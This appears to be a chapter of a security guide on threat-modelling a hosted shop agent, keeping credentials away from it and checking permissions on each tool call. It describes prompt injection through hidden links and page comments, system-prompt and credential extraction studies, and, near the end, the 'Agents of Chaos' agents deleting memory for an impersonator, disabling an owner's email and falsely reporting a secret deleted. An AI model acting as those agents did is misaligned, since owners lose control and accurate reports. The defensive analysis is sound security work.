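The shop's `fetch_page` has this weakness too. A customer could give it the address of an internal system or the metadata service. Some cloud providers require a special header on metadata requests, which a plain page download wouldn't include, but the shop should not count on that.

The figure of seven out of sixteen is weak evidence about agents in general, because the companies were all young and Casco published no standard criterion for counting an agent as compromised. Casco also had a commercial reason to find faults, and it kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't check the results. The descriptions of the faults are more useful than the count, because any operator can look for the same three faults in its own system.

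The IBM tests also suggest that such faults aren't limited to rushed start-ups. The two products had gone through stricter development and review, yet Eykholt and colleagues broke out of the intended limits of both. They got from the GitHub assistant's container to cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. Code on the agent-building platform could connect to any outside address. The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure because it already hosted other applications, but the monitoring didn't flag the agent's malicious actions because they came from a trusted internal service.

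### Five sources of harm

After listing what the agent can reach, the operator should consider who or what might cause each bad result. A hosted agent has five main sources of harm.

A curious user might change one digit of an order number to see what happens, or ask the agent what tools it has. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an open-source personal assistant, lists the question about tools as a threat with low remaining risk and no specific defence. That is reasonable if every tool is safe for a stranger to use. But MITRE's *Tool Definitions* says attackers use the same information to find the most valuable agents, and Casco looked for it in every test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attackers by their knowledge as well as their goals and capabilities. For a public agent, it is safest to assume that attackers already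 know what it can reach.

A fraudster wants something specific, such as a refund for goods that arrived. This group also includes someone looking for a former partner's address. These users may be patient and open several accounts. They may also lie about a parcel, which is not an attack on the model.

Another tenant can cause harm through whatever tenants share. The shop's tenants are its individual customers, who share a sandbox, a memory store and any shop-wide limit on refunds. On the platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested, data remained in storage from one container to the next, so one user might have found files from another's session. A customer could also use up the shop's daily refund limit by noon, and honest customers would then have to wait until the next day.

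Someone without an account may also be able to misuse the agent, by writing content that it reads. In the GitHub case, anyone who could open a bug report could put instructions in a link with no visible text. The repository's owner saw an ordinary report and tagged it for the assistant, which also read the hidden instructions. The developers had treated the tag as consent to anything the agent then did, although the owner couldn't see what they were consenting to. Such an attack can last longer if the agent has memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may keep acting on false information in its memory long after the original source is gone. For example, a page that the shop's agent read in March could affect a refund in June.

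Threat models can easily miss the mistakes an agent makes for an honest user, because there is no attacker. Suppose a customer has two late parcels and asks for a refund on one, but the agent refunds the other. Every permission check passes because both orders belong to the customer. The customer would probably catch the mistake if a confirmation button showed the order, and the shop could limit the damage by making refunds easy to reverse.

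### What OWASP and MITRE add

Published lists of risks can help an operator find missing rows. OWASP has one list for agents and another for language-model applications, whose current version is from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The rest are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text, often used to search documents), and improper output handling. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the ten categories are the same as in 2025, but eight have changed position.

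Several entries suggest additions to the shop's inventory. Unbounded consumption is a reminder to include the bill from the AI company. Improper output handling concerns other software that uses the model's text without checking it, so it belongs with the destinations. OWASP has widened hidden context exposure from the system prompt alone to any context that users aren't meant to see but could read back. At the shop, this includes staff notes in order records.

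Excessive agency has risen to third place in OWASP's ranking of risks. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and recorded incidents agree most clearly on this risk. The case for limiting an agent's tools therefore rests on recorded incidents as well as expert opinion.

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its list for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entries, which include goal hijacking, misuse of legitimate tools, and abuse of identity and privilege. The entry on privilege covers agents that reuse or leak inherited credentials, so it supports asking whose authority each tool uses. The entry on supply chains supports asking who wrote each tool and who can change it, which the shop might not have asked.

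MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Its July 2026 release groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims such as gaining access, stealing credentials and removing data. It marks each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. ATLAS warns that agents often have more permissions than ordinary users. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. Because the catalogue changes this often, a threat model that uses ATLAS should name the release.

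Some ATLAS techniques involve data stores that an operator might overlook. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes attackers using an agent's tools to search shared documents, code repositories and chat systems for passwords. Before giving its agent access to an internal staff handbook, the shop would need to check the handbook for passwords.

ATLAS leaves out honest mistakes, because it describes each tactic as something an adversary is trying to do. OWASP's entry on excessive agency includes them, and lists a model's invented or confused output as a common trigger. Neither source can cover what a particular operator's tools do. For example, no heading on OWASP's list for applications mentions a missing permission check, the simplest fault Casco described, so an operator who read only the headings could miss it.

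Filling in each threat's row accurately matters more than finding the right label for it. OpenClaw's threat model lists the question "What tools do you have?" under access to a model's interface, though ATLAS has a closer entry for discovering an agent's tools. The label doesn't change what a user could do with the answer. OpenClaw's format is still worth copying because each entry includes the risk that remains after current defences.

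### The shop's inventory

The table covers the shop's five tools, its memory and its database key, with the most urgent rows first. The worst results listed are those that could happen with the agent as the shop first built it.

| Item | Whose authority it uses | What the model supplies | Worst result if the user chose it all | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `run_code` | The server account it runs under | A whole program | Steals the database key, copies all 40,000 customers' orders and rewrites the harness | Remove, and add a tool that only totals a bill |
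| Database key | The shop's | Nothing directly, but `run_code` may be able to read it | An outsider reads every order until the shop changes the key | Narrow: keep it away from anything the model controls |
| `get_order` | The shop's, through the key | Order number | Reveals every customer's address, one order at a time | Narrow to the signed-in customer's orders |
| `fetch_page` | The shop server's, including its access to internal systems | Web address | Opens internal systems, or sends private data to a stranger | Narrow to the couriers' sites, including after redirects |
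| `issue_refund` | The shop's, over its payment account | Order number and amount | Pays out up to $200 on every order | Narrow with checks and caps, and accept some false claims |
| Memory | The shop's | The text of each note | Plants false information in later conversations, perhaps another customer's | Narrow: the harness chooses the account, and customers may mislead only their own agent |
| `search_articles` | The shop's | Search words | Finds unpublished drafts, if the index contains any | Accept, after removing drafts from the index |

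`run_code` comes first because it can reach most of the other items. The shop can replace it with a small function that adds up disputed bills. Removing the tool also makes the database key easier to protect. The shop could protect the key further with a credential broker, a service outside the model's reach that attaches credentials to approved requests.

Although `get_order` returns only one record at a time, a script calling it every ten seconds could read 40,000 orders in less than five days. The tool ranks above `issue_refund` because the shop can absorb or recover some lost money but can't take back an address once a stranger has read it.

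After these changes, combining the rows again leaves a less serious risk. The agent can still read the customer's address and open a courier's website, so a hostile instruction could make it send the address to a courier, but the courier delivering the parcel already has it. If the shop uses several couriers, it can reduce the leak further by letting the agent open only the website of the courier handling that order.

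### When not to deploy

The Frontier Model Forum describes one possible rule, which is to refuse to deploy any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the Forum's example, an attacker's email tells an agent to collect sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them. The attack fails if the agent can't read strangers' emails, can't read the sensitive messages, or can send only to approved recipients.

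Taken literally, the rule is too strict for a hosted agent, because it would stop the agent from telling customers about their own orders. A public chat box already meets two of the three conditions, since the customer's message is untrusted and the reply goes to someone outside the shop. "Private data" should therefore mean data that at least one person whose words are in the context has no right to see. The rule is also too lenient, because it covers only data theft and would allow an agent that can read nothing private but can issue unlimited refunds.

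A better rule is to deploy the agent only when code prevents every result in the inventory that the shop or its customers could not bear, or limits it to a bearable size. This includes results that come from combining rows. Spending caps can make false refunds bearable, but they don't help a person whose former partner is looking for their address, so the shop has to prevent the agent from disclosing it at all.

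As first built, the agent fails on at least four rows: `run_code`, the database key, `get_order` and `fetch_page`. It probably fails on `issue_refund` too, since the only limit is $200 per call, and refunding one order for each customer could cost up to $8 million. With the changes in the table, the largest loss the shop knowingly accepts is the $1,000 a day in refunds it lets the agent make on customers' word. The shop can also apply the rule to one tool at a time. For example, if it hasn't restricted `fetch_page` by the launch date, it can leave that tool out and link customers to the courier's tracking page.

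## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An attacker can do more damage by stealing a key than by tricking the agent. Someone who tricks the shop's agent is still limited to its tools, but someone who copies the database key may be able to connect to the database directly and download everything. The key also keeps working until the shop changes it.

The remedy is to keep credentials out of every place that the model, or code it writes, can read. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, an article from Auth0, a company that sells login software, recommends not giving the agent secrets. This rule is easy to break without noticing.

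### How a credential becomes obtainable by conversation

An Auth0 article describes a real case in which an agent's system prompt contained an API key, a password that one program uses to call another, and shows how a reasonable developer might put one there. Suppose an agent needs a tool that sends notifications to customers' phones, and the notification service requires a key with each request. The developer lists the key among the tool's arguments, next to the message and the device. The model writes those arguments, so the developer has to give it the key and puts it in the system prompt. The tool works without errors, so the developer may not notice that the key is now part of every conversation.

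A credential can also arrive in a tool result. A simple harness copies whatever a tool returns into the context, including error messages. If `get_order` failed to connect to the database, a poorly written error message could include the connection details and password. The agent might then repeat them to a customer who asked what went wrong.

An agent that can run code or read files may find credentials in its sandbox. Operators often pass keys to programs as environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Code running in the program can usually read them, and so can other programs it launches. Configuration files pose a similar risk. Casco's code obtained its credential from the cloud provider's metadata service, which code in a sandbox can sometimes reach even when the sandbox contains no keys.

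A user can steal a credential that the model never sees. If a tool attaches a key to each request and the user can choose where the request goes, the user can have the key sent to their own server. Casco's repository case worked this way.

Users sometimes supply credentials themselves by pasting a password into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, once a reusable secret enters the context, the system copies it into conversation history, logs, saved memory, generated code and error reports. An attack or an ordinary model error can then reveal or misuse any of those copies, and a long-lived key still works outside the agent.

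If the shop found its database key in the system prompt, deleting the line would not be enough, because months of logs might also contain the key. The shop would have to replace the key so that the old copies stopped working. David C's advice to log the model's full input makes such copies more likely, though the logs are still worth having.

### System prompts are neither secrets nor controls

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a database password, the mistake was storing the password there. Suppose instead that the leaked prompt says administrators may edit any user's record, and a user gains that access by claiming to be an administrator. The developer's mistake was then to let the model decide who is an administrator. Hiding the prompt better would correct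 neither mistake. OWASP also points out that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and watching what it refuses.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP says learning the limit could help an attacker get around it. As with the shop's $200 refund limit, this is true only if the limit is in the prompt and not in code.

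However, some rules lose value when people know them. If the shop's agent refunds up to $50 without proof, a fraudster who learns this will claim $49. The shop can keep the threshold in the code of `issue_refund`, where the model can't read it. Patient fraudsters may still find it by trial and error, so the cap on total losses has to work even when they know the threshold.

Recent measurements support OWASP's advice. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms. They sent each query ten times. Where they couldn't ask the developer to confirm a leak, they counted one only if consistent text appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed. In total, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, and the rate on each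 platform was between 81.0% and 93.5%. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions against revealing the prompt.

Most of these leaks revealed only how the application worked. About 1.6%, which would be roughly 17 applications, exposed access secrets such as API keys and private service addresses. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put a map service's key in the prompt so that the agent could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use the key at the developer's expense.

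*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. Its automated agent questioned 41 commercial models and counted all 41 as successful extractions, using the generous criterion that different attempts produce similar descriptions. Of the results, 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines, and only 2% were verbatim. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which suggests that some of them were repeating training material instead of a prompt.

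Zheng and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled test on four models with prompts they knew. They scored how closely the extracted text matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676, only 6% lower, when the prompt included a simple instruction not to reveal it. For one model, the score rose slightly. A detailed description of known extraction methods lowered the average to 0.587, which still leaves an attacker with much of the content.

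System prompts become harder to extract as agents become more complicated. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested an older attack on 150 prompts of increasing complexity, from short persona descriptions to real commercial prompts of about 4,000 tokens. The attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and even less when the software showed users only the final answer. This protection may not last, because the paper also presents a new attack that recovers more from complex agents than the older ones do.

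Companies can reasonably reply to OWASP that a prompt can be worth money even if it contains no passwords. A competitor who copies it may get months of refinement for free. *PSM* (2025) calls the prompt the "secret sauce" of many commercial products, and *PromptCOS* (2025) notes that specialised markets for prompts already exist. *PSM* rewrites a prompt in advance so that it leaks less while still doing its job, and *PromptCOS* adds a watermark that can help an owner show that someone else is using the prompt.

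Another option is to detect people who are trying to extract the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious messages and for groups of related questions within a session. It caught 91% to 100% of the attacks in mixed traffic and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. It does not cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

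Modest protection of this kind makes sense for a company whose product is largely its prompt. It makes less sense for the shop, which could block 34 of every 1,000 honest messages to protect rules that already appear in its returns policy. The shop would do better to write its system prompt as if it were public. Credentials don't belong in either system prompt, because this defence only reduces leakage and an attacker needs to see a key only once.

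### Debug output in 17,022 agent skills

Developers who keep keys out of their prompts may still expose them to the agent through tool results. The largest study of this problem, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. A skill is a package of written instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as managing a calendar.

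Automated searches for credential handling reduced the sample to 3,156 suspicious skills. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times in normal use and three times with hostile text in the material that the skill read. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 1,708 separate issues in 520 of them, or 3.1% of the original sample. In 83 of the skills, the author had built the leak deliberately. Carelessness caused the problems in the other 437, which accounted for 1,371 of the issues.

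Debug output caused 1,007 of those 1,371 issues, or 73.5%. While writing a program, developers often print values to the screen to see whether it is working, and some forget to remove the print statements. In ordinary software, the printed text might go to a terminal that only the developer sees. An agent's harness usually captures it as the tool's result and adds it to the context. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's access and refresh tokens each time it ran, so anyone who could question the agent afterwards could ask for them. (A refresh token is a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.)

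Keys written directly into skills were the next most common problem, with 249 issues in 107 skills. Some keys that developers removed from their own repositories remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made.

The study probably misses some leaks, because its code analysis didn't follow a credential from one variable to another. It also covers a single marketplace, and most of these skills run on the user's own computer. When a skill prints a token there, the user sees a credential they already have, and the danger comes mainly from hostile content. But if the shop's hosted agent printed the shop's database key in a conversation, it would show the key to a customer who shouldn't have it.

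Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from printed output before it reaches the model. This helps, but pattern matching misses credentials in unfamiliar formats. The shop can do better by having each tool return only a fixed set of fields. For `get_order`, these would be the contents, address and status. Everything else the tool prints should go to a log the model can't read, and error messages should reach the model only as a short code, such as "database unavailable".

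### Letting the model decide where a credential goes

Agents that hold passwords so they can sign in to websites for their users have to decide which websites are genuine. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this, using made-up account details and simulated websites. Each fake site had a matching genuine one, so the test could also count how often a model failed to complete legitimate tasks.

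In one part of the test, a user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. The models sent account information to the fake site in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. In another part, the agent was only sorting an inbox, and nobody had asked it to sign in. Every model leaked less often in this part but also left more genuine requests unfinished. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of cases and failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests.

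The researchers then gave the models each service's official domain and told them to compare it with the link before entering a password. When users asked them to sign in, all seven models leaked less than they had with no guidance. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of genuine tasks it left unfinished fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. The weakest model's leak rate fell only from 83.9% to 71.9%.

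Even with this instruction, most models missed one kind of deception, in which the domain was correct but the address began with "http" instead of "https". The connection was therefore unencrypted, and someone on the network could have read the password. The models saw that the domain names matched and sent the password. One in eight of the fake sites (12.5%) used this trick. With the instruction, the two best models had leak rates of 12.0% and 12.5%, so they may have caught almost everything else.

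The instruction was still only text in the model's context. Ordinary code could require an encrypted connection, a valid certificate and an exact match with the service's official domain before releasing a password. These checks would stop all eight kinds of deception in the benchmark. Newer models may score better than these seven, but they would still be estimating what a few lines of code can check.

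A hosted agent can often avoid the decision. The shop's agent doesn't need to find its order database, because the shop knows the address and can set it in the code. This also avoids a problem that Ahmed and colleagues found. When a user had a real task to finish and the link was fake, the best model reached the genuine site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases.

Models can also leak credentials when no one is trying to deceive them. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) had an agent fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent put its whole credential store in the email field, including a password, an API key and a GitHub token. It ran on a small model designed to work without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about better models. But in another of their tests, an agent gave its user a refresh token on request and only afterwards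 warned that the token was no longer safe and needed replacing.

### The exposed ClawdBot servers

In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of personal AI agents whose control pages anyone on the internet could open. The agents ran on ClawdBot, later renamed OpenClaw. According to MITRE (2026), the researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the agents' configuration files and use the agents' skills through the chat window. In at least one case, this gave the researcher root access (full control) inside the agent's container.

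According to MITRE, some of the exposed agents had no login, and the researcher got past the login on others because a proxy, a server that passes on requests, was misconfigured. The configuration files contained keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for adding devices to Signal accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) identifies the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, who said that an intruder could also download months of private messages and impersonate the owner.

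The number of such servers seems to have grown. SOCRadar, a security company, counted 1,009 reachable from the internet under the old name and later 17,903 under the new one. Some of these servers may have a working login, so the figures are an upper limit on how many an outsider could get into without logging in.

ClawdBot's designers meant it for one trusted owner, who might reasonably keep all their keys in one file. When owners put it on the internet without a working login, it effectively became a hosted agent open to strangers. Closing the control pages would have stopped this intrusion, but it would not have protected the keys from anyone who could talk to the agent by another route because, as Kirk and Daly point out, the file is unencrypted and the agent can read it.

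### How a credential broker works

A better design lets the model request an action without giving it the credentials to carry it out. Auth0 describes this as separating deciding from doing. The model decides that the agent should look up order 5512, and ordinary code obtains the credential and looks it up. *How 1Password secures agent architectures* (Malnick, 2026) recommends the same division. It treats everything in the context as untrusted and has the surrounding code add secrets and block or allow outgoing requests. Auth0 and 1Password both sell products for managing credentials, but OWASP, a non-profit, also tells developers to keep credentials in systems that the model can't access directly.

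The code that obtains the credential can be a credential broker. With one, a call to `get_order` would go like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call that names `get_order` and order 5512. The tool has no argument for a credential, so the model has no reason to know one.
2. The harness checks that the tool exists, that 5512 is a valid order number and that this customer may make this request.
3. The harness sends the approved request to the broker, with the customer's account number from the signed-in session. The broker confirms that the request came from the harness.
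4. The broker creates a token that allows its holder to read this customer's orders for five minutes. It attaches the token to the request and sends both to the order database, at an address that the shop fixed in advance.
5. The database checks the token and returns the order if it belongs to that customer.
6. The harness adds the order's contents, address and status to the context. It leaves out the token, the technical headers and any raw error messages.

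The model sees only the beginning and end of this process. If a user persuades it to reveal everything in its context, they get an order number and some details of their own order.

The token is a second line of defence. If one leaks, perhaps because someone left a print statement in the broker, it gives access to very little and soon stops working. Kirk and Daly also advise against long-lived tokens. A lookup takes seconds, so the shop could set an even shorter limit, but five minutes allows for slow connections and clocks that disagree.

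The broker still needs a powerful credential to create these tokens, so the shop has reduced the risk and moved what remains to the broker. The shop should run the broker on a separate machine that accepts requests only from the harness and never runs code written by the model. If code in the agent's sandbox could contact the broker directly and pose as the harness, a user could request tokens without passing the harness's checks.

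A service that holds many credentials also attracts attackers. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that its customers had stored for their applications. It advised the affected customers to replace them. The incident shows that an operator needs a quick way to replace every key in the broker at once, but not that a broker is worse than keys scattered across prompts and files.

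### An evaluation from September 2026

Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic, tested the company's commercial version of this design, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. Code written by an agent receives the name of a connection, such as one to GitHub, but not its key. The vault adds the key after a request has left the agent's code, and only if the request is going to the address registered for that connection.

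The researchers ran code in the product's sandbox and tried to find the keys. They searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. They sent requests to three public websites that repeat back whatever they receive, which would have revealed a key if the vault had attached one. They also tried to use a key with an unrelated service and to reach the metadata services of two cloud providers. None of these attempts produced a credential. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no key. This check was necessary because a sandbox with no internet connection would have passed most of the other tests.

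All 16 checks had the expected result. However, a request to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header when the service required it in the URL. No key leaked, so the failure was safe, but an operator with dozens of connections would have to test each one.

The evaluation shows that the design can work. The researchers acknowledge that sixteen checks chosen by a vendor's own staff can't show how often it fails. They didn't test redirects, in which an approved address sends the request on to another one, or what happens if an attacker takes over an approved address. They also didn't test how the product renews tokens or separates one customer's credentials from another's. The experiment therefore adds no evidence for using short-lived tokens, and the case for them rests on reasoning about what a thief could do with one.

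### Environment variables, proxies and brokers

Many operators keep keys in environment variables. Auth0 considers this acceptable as long as the values never enter the context, but recommends dedicated secret managers for live systems. An environment variable is reasonably safe when the agent has only a few fixed tools and none of them can read it, but an agent that can run code in the same environment can print every variable with one line. The shop's original design had this fault if the server stored the database key in an environment variable, because `run_code` ran on that server.

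Another common arrangement puts a proxy between the sandbox and the internet. Code in the sandbox sends a request without credentials, and the proxy adds the right ones if the destination is on its list. This suits agents that must run code, such as programming assistants, because existing programs need few changes. Corvic's vault works in much the same way.

A proxy that checks only the destination can allow too much. If it adds a GitHub key to every request to GitHub, the agent can delete repositories as well as read them, provided the key allows both. The operator can limit the kinds of request and the addresses within the site that the proxy allows. The proxy should also not follow redirects to other sites. If an approved site repeats the request's headers in an error message, the response could carry the key back to the sandbox, so the proxy may need to remove the key from responses.

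| Arrangement | Can the agent's own code read the credential? | What limits the damage if the agent misbehaves? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variable in the sandbox | Yes | Only the permissions of the key |
| Environment variable in a separate harness | No, unless a tool returns it | The code of each tool |
| Proxy that adds a long-lived key | No, unless a site sends it back | The proxy's rules and the permissions of the key |
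| Broker that adds a short-lived, narrow token | No, unless a site sends it back | The broker's rules, the scope of the token and its expiry |

The approach in the second row may be a sensible start for a small shop with a few fixed tools, because it takes almost no work and prevents the most common leaks. The broker is worth the extra work when a single key gives access to many people's data, as the shop's key does.

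### The shop's database key before and after

The shop's original key can read the orders of all 40,000 customers. If the shop changes it once a year, a thief who copies a new key on its first day can use it for the whole year. With the broker, a lookup can leak at most a token that reads one customer's orders and expires after five minutes.

The shop could also make only one of the two changes, and the table shows what each would achieve:

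| What could leak | Customers whose orders it can read | Longest time it works, in hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original key, changed yearly | 40,000 | 8,760 |
| Five-minute token for all orders | 40,000 | 0.08 |
| Year-long token for one customer's orders | 1 | 8,760 |
| Five-minute token for one customer's orders | 1 | 0.08 |

Limiting the token to one customer matters more than limiting its lifetime. A program with access to the whole database might copy 40,000 customers' orders in under five minutes, so a thief who used the token in the second row immediately could do nearly as much harm as with the original key. The short lifetime helps most when someone finds a leaked token later, such as in an old log file. It also stops a thief from returning every week for new orders.

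These figures cover only what could leak through the agent. An attacker who broke into the broker could still create tokens for all 40,000 customers. Breaking into the broker is much harder than attacking the agent through conversation, because the broker reads no customer messages and accepts only a few fixed kinds of request.

The shop must first remove `run_code` and set up the broker with a new credential, then switch `get_order` to the broker and cancel the old key. If it left the old key active as a backup, any copy in a log or configuration file would still give access to the whole database, and the first row of the table would still apply.

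### Misusing a key without seeing it

An attacker can get an agent to use a key even if the agent can't read it. The fraudster in the phone company example only needed an agent that would send his messages, and a broker would have attached the correct credential to each one.

Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying their estimates of likelihood and impact for a maximum score of 25. With the vault, the score fell from 25 to 4 for a user pasting a secret into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a key that can delete files does not stop a request to delete them.

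For the shop, the remaining risk is greatest with `issue_refund`. The broker could hold the key to the payment account and release it only for refunds to the card that paid for the order. A customer then couldn't steal the key or send the money to someone else. But a customer could still receive a parcel and persuade the agent that it never arrived. The model would then make a well-formed tool call, the broker would attach a valid token, and the payment company would pay. To prevent this, the shop's code has to check the courier's record before it asks for the token.

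## Checking the user's permission on every tool call

A credential broker attaches a valid token to every request the harness approves, so the harness must approve only requests the user is allowed to make. A login is not enough to establish this, because all 40,000 of the shop's customers can sign in, but each may see only a few orders. Each time the agent calls a tool, some code has to check that the user is allowed to take that action on that record.

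*Why LLM Authorization is Hard*, published by Oso, which sells authorisation software, gives the example of an employee whose permission to delete expense reports doesn't by itself establish which reports she may delete. Oso defines an agent's proper permissions as the overlap between what the agent may do, what the user may do and what the task requires. If a customer asks where order 5512 is, the overlap is permission to read that one order, even if the customer has six others and the agent can issue refunds. Code can enforce the agent's and the user's permissions fairly easily. Limiting the agent to the task is harder, because the system has to infer the task from the customer's words, and the customer can influence any model that does this.

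Agents in real use sometimes ignore the user's permissions. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Beede reports a month of attacks on two workplace agents in the chat program Slack. The agents acted with the permissions of powerful service accounts instead of those of the employee who was asking.

### The user's identity comes from the session

The harness should take the user's identity from the authenticated session, the record that a server creates when someone signs in and later looks up using their browser's cookie. A customer can't change this record by typing a message. The model can identify the user only from its context, where anyone can type "I am customer 17".

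This is why Goedecke prefers `fetch_messages()` to `fetch_messages(user_id)`. The shorter signature, or list of arguments, leaves the model nowhere to put another person's identity.

Agents that answer email have no such session, and some rely on whatever identity is given in the message. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes agents that accepted a forged sender, and one that went ahead with a $4,200 refund because it believed an invented approval.

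In Beede's test, Slack threads with several participants led an agent to reveal Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. The harness should attach the identity of whoever sent the latest request, but everyone in the thread will still see the answer. An agent in a shared thread is safer if it fetches only what every participant is allowed to see.

### Quarkslab's medical assistant

The security company Quarkslab built FailMed AI, a deliberately flawed medical assistant, to demonstrate a missing permission check and how to fix it. The tester signed in as John Doe, patient 1. The login worked, but the agent's tool, `get_patient_medical_history(patient_id)`, returned the record for any number the model supplied, so John Doe could read another patient's history by asking for it.

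Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt saying the agent could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the tester gave the agent a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment requesting everything on patient 2, the agent retrieved and printed that patient's data.

Quarkslab published two repairs, both to the tool. One keeps the `patient_id` argument and compares it with the session's user before fetching anything. The other takes no arguments and always fetches the session user's own record. With the tool repaired, the hidden comment failed even under the original, weaker prompt.

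The version without arguments leaves less room for error. The published code for the other version, for example, compares a variable that the function never defines, perhaps because Quarkslab shortened it for the article. But keeping the argument means that a request for patient 2 shows up in the logs as a refusal. Without it, a manipulated model fetches John Doe's record and nobody learns of the attempt.

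The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in a deliberately vulnerable application. It doesn't show how often a current model would obey the hidden comment. The repair works regardless of what the model does.

### Leaving permission to the model: Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a larger experiment in which models had to judge for themselves whom to obey. Six agents ran in a live laboratory environment in February 2026, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to them and trying to break them.

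The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, named in its configuration files, but other people could message it too.

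The agents did most of what researchers with no authority over them asked, including listing, creating and transferring files. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it along with bank and medical details when asked for the whole email. A permission check on the email itself would have had the same result for both requests.

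A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their Discord display name to match. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the same and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name, and Ash accepted it there. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to have Ash send a defamatory message to its email contacts.

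Other failures involved no false identity:

- Ash disabled its owner's email setup to protect a stranger's secret, and reported the secret deleted when the email was still on the server.
- A researcher overloaded an email server by sending an agent ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each.
- Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other kept going for about an hour.
- A researcher who complained about a breach of privacy pressed Ash into deleting memory entries and agreeing to leave the Discord server, until Chris told it to stay.
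- Ash stored a link to a set of rules that a researcher could edit. It refused the researcher's later additions about half the time, but complied in every case once the researcher had reworded them, and removed several people from the server.

Many attacks failed. An agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in images, and resisted more than 14 variations of one approach. Ash refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly. But the results were inconsistent. Of the two agents running the same Claude model, one refused to move a file for a researcher and the other moved it. Both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They then checked the story by asking that same account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story were true.

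Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, and so tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. That may well be right, but even a better stakeholder model would still be based on text that strangers can write. The more immediate fault was that no code checked permissions. If the harness had compared the sender's Discord ID with the owner's before running a privileged command, the false display name would not have worked in any channel. The paper suggests putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, which is weaker because the model can fail to check it. Neither measure would help if someone stole the owner's Discord account.

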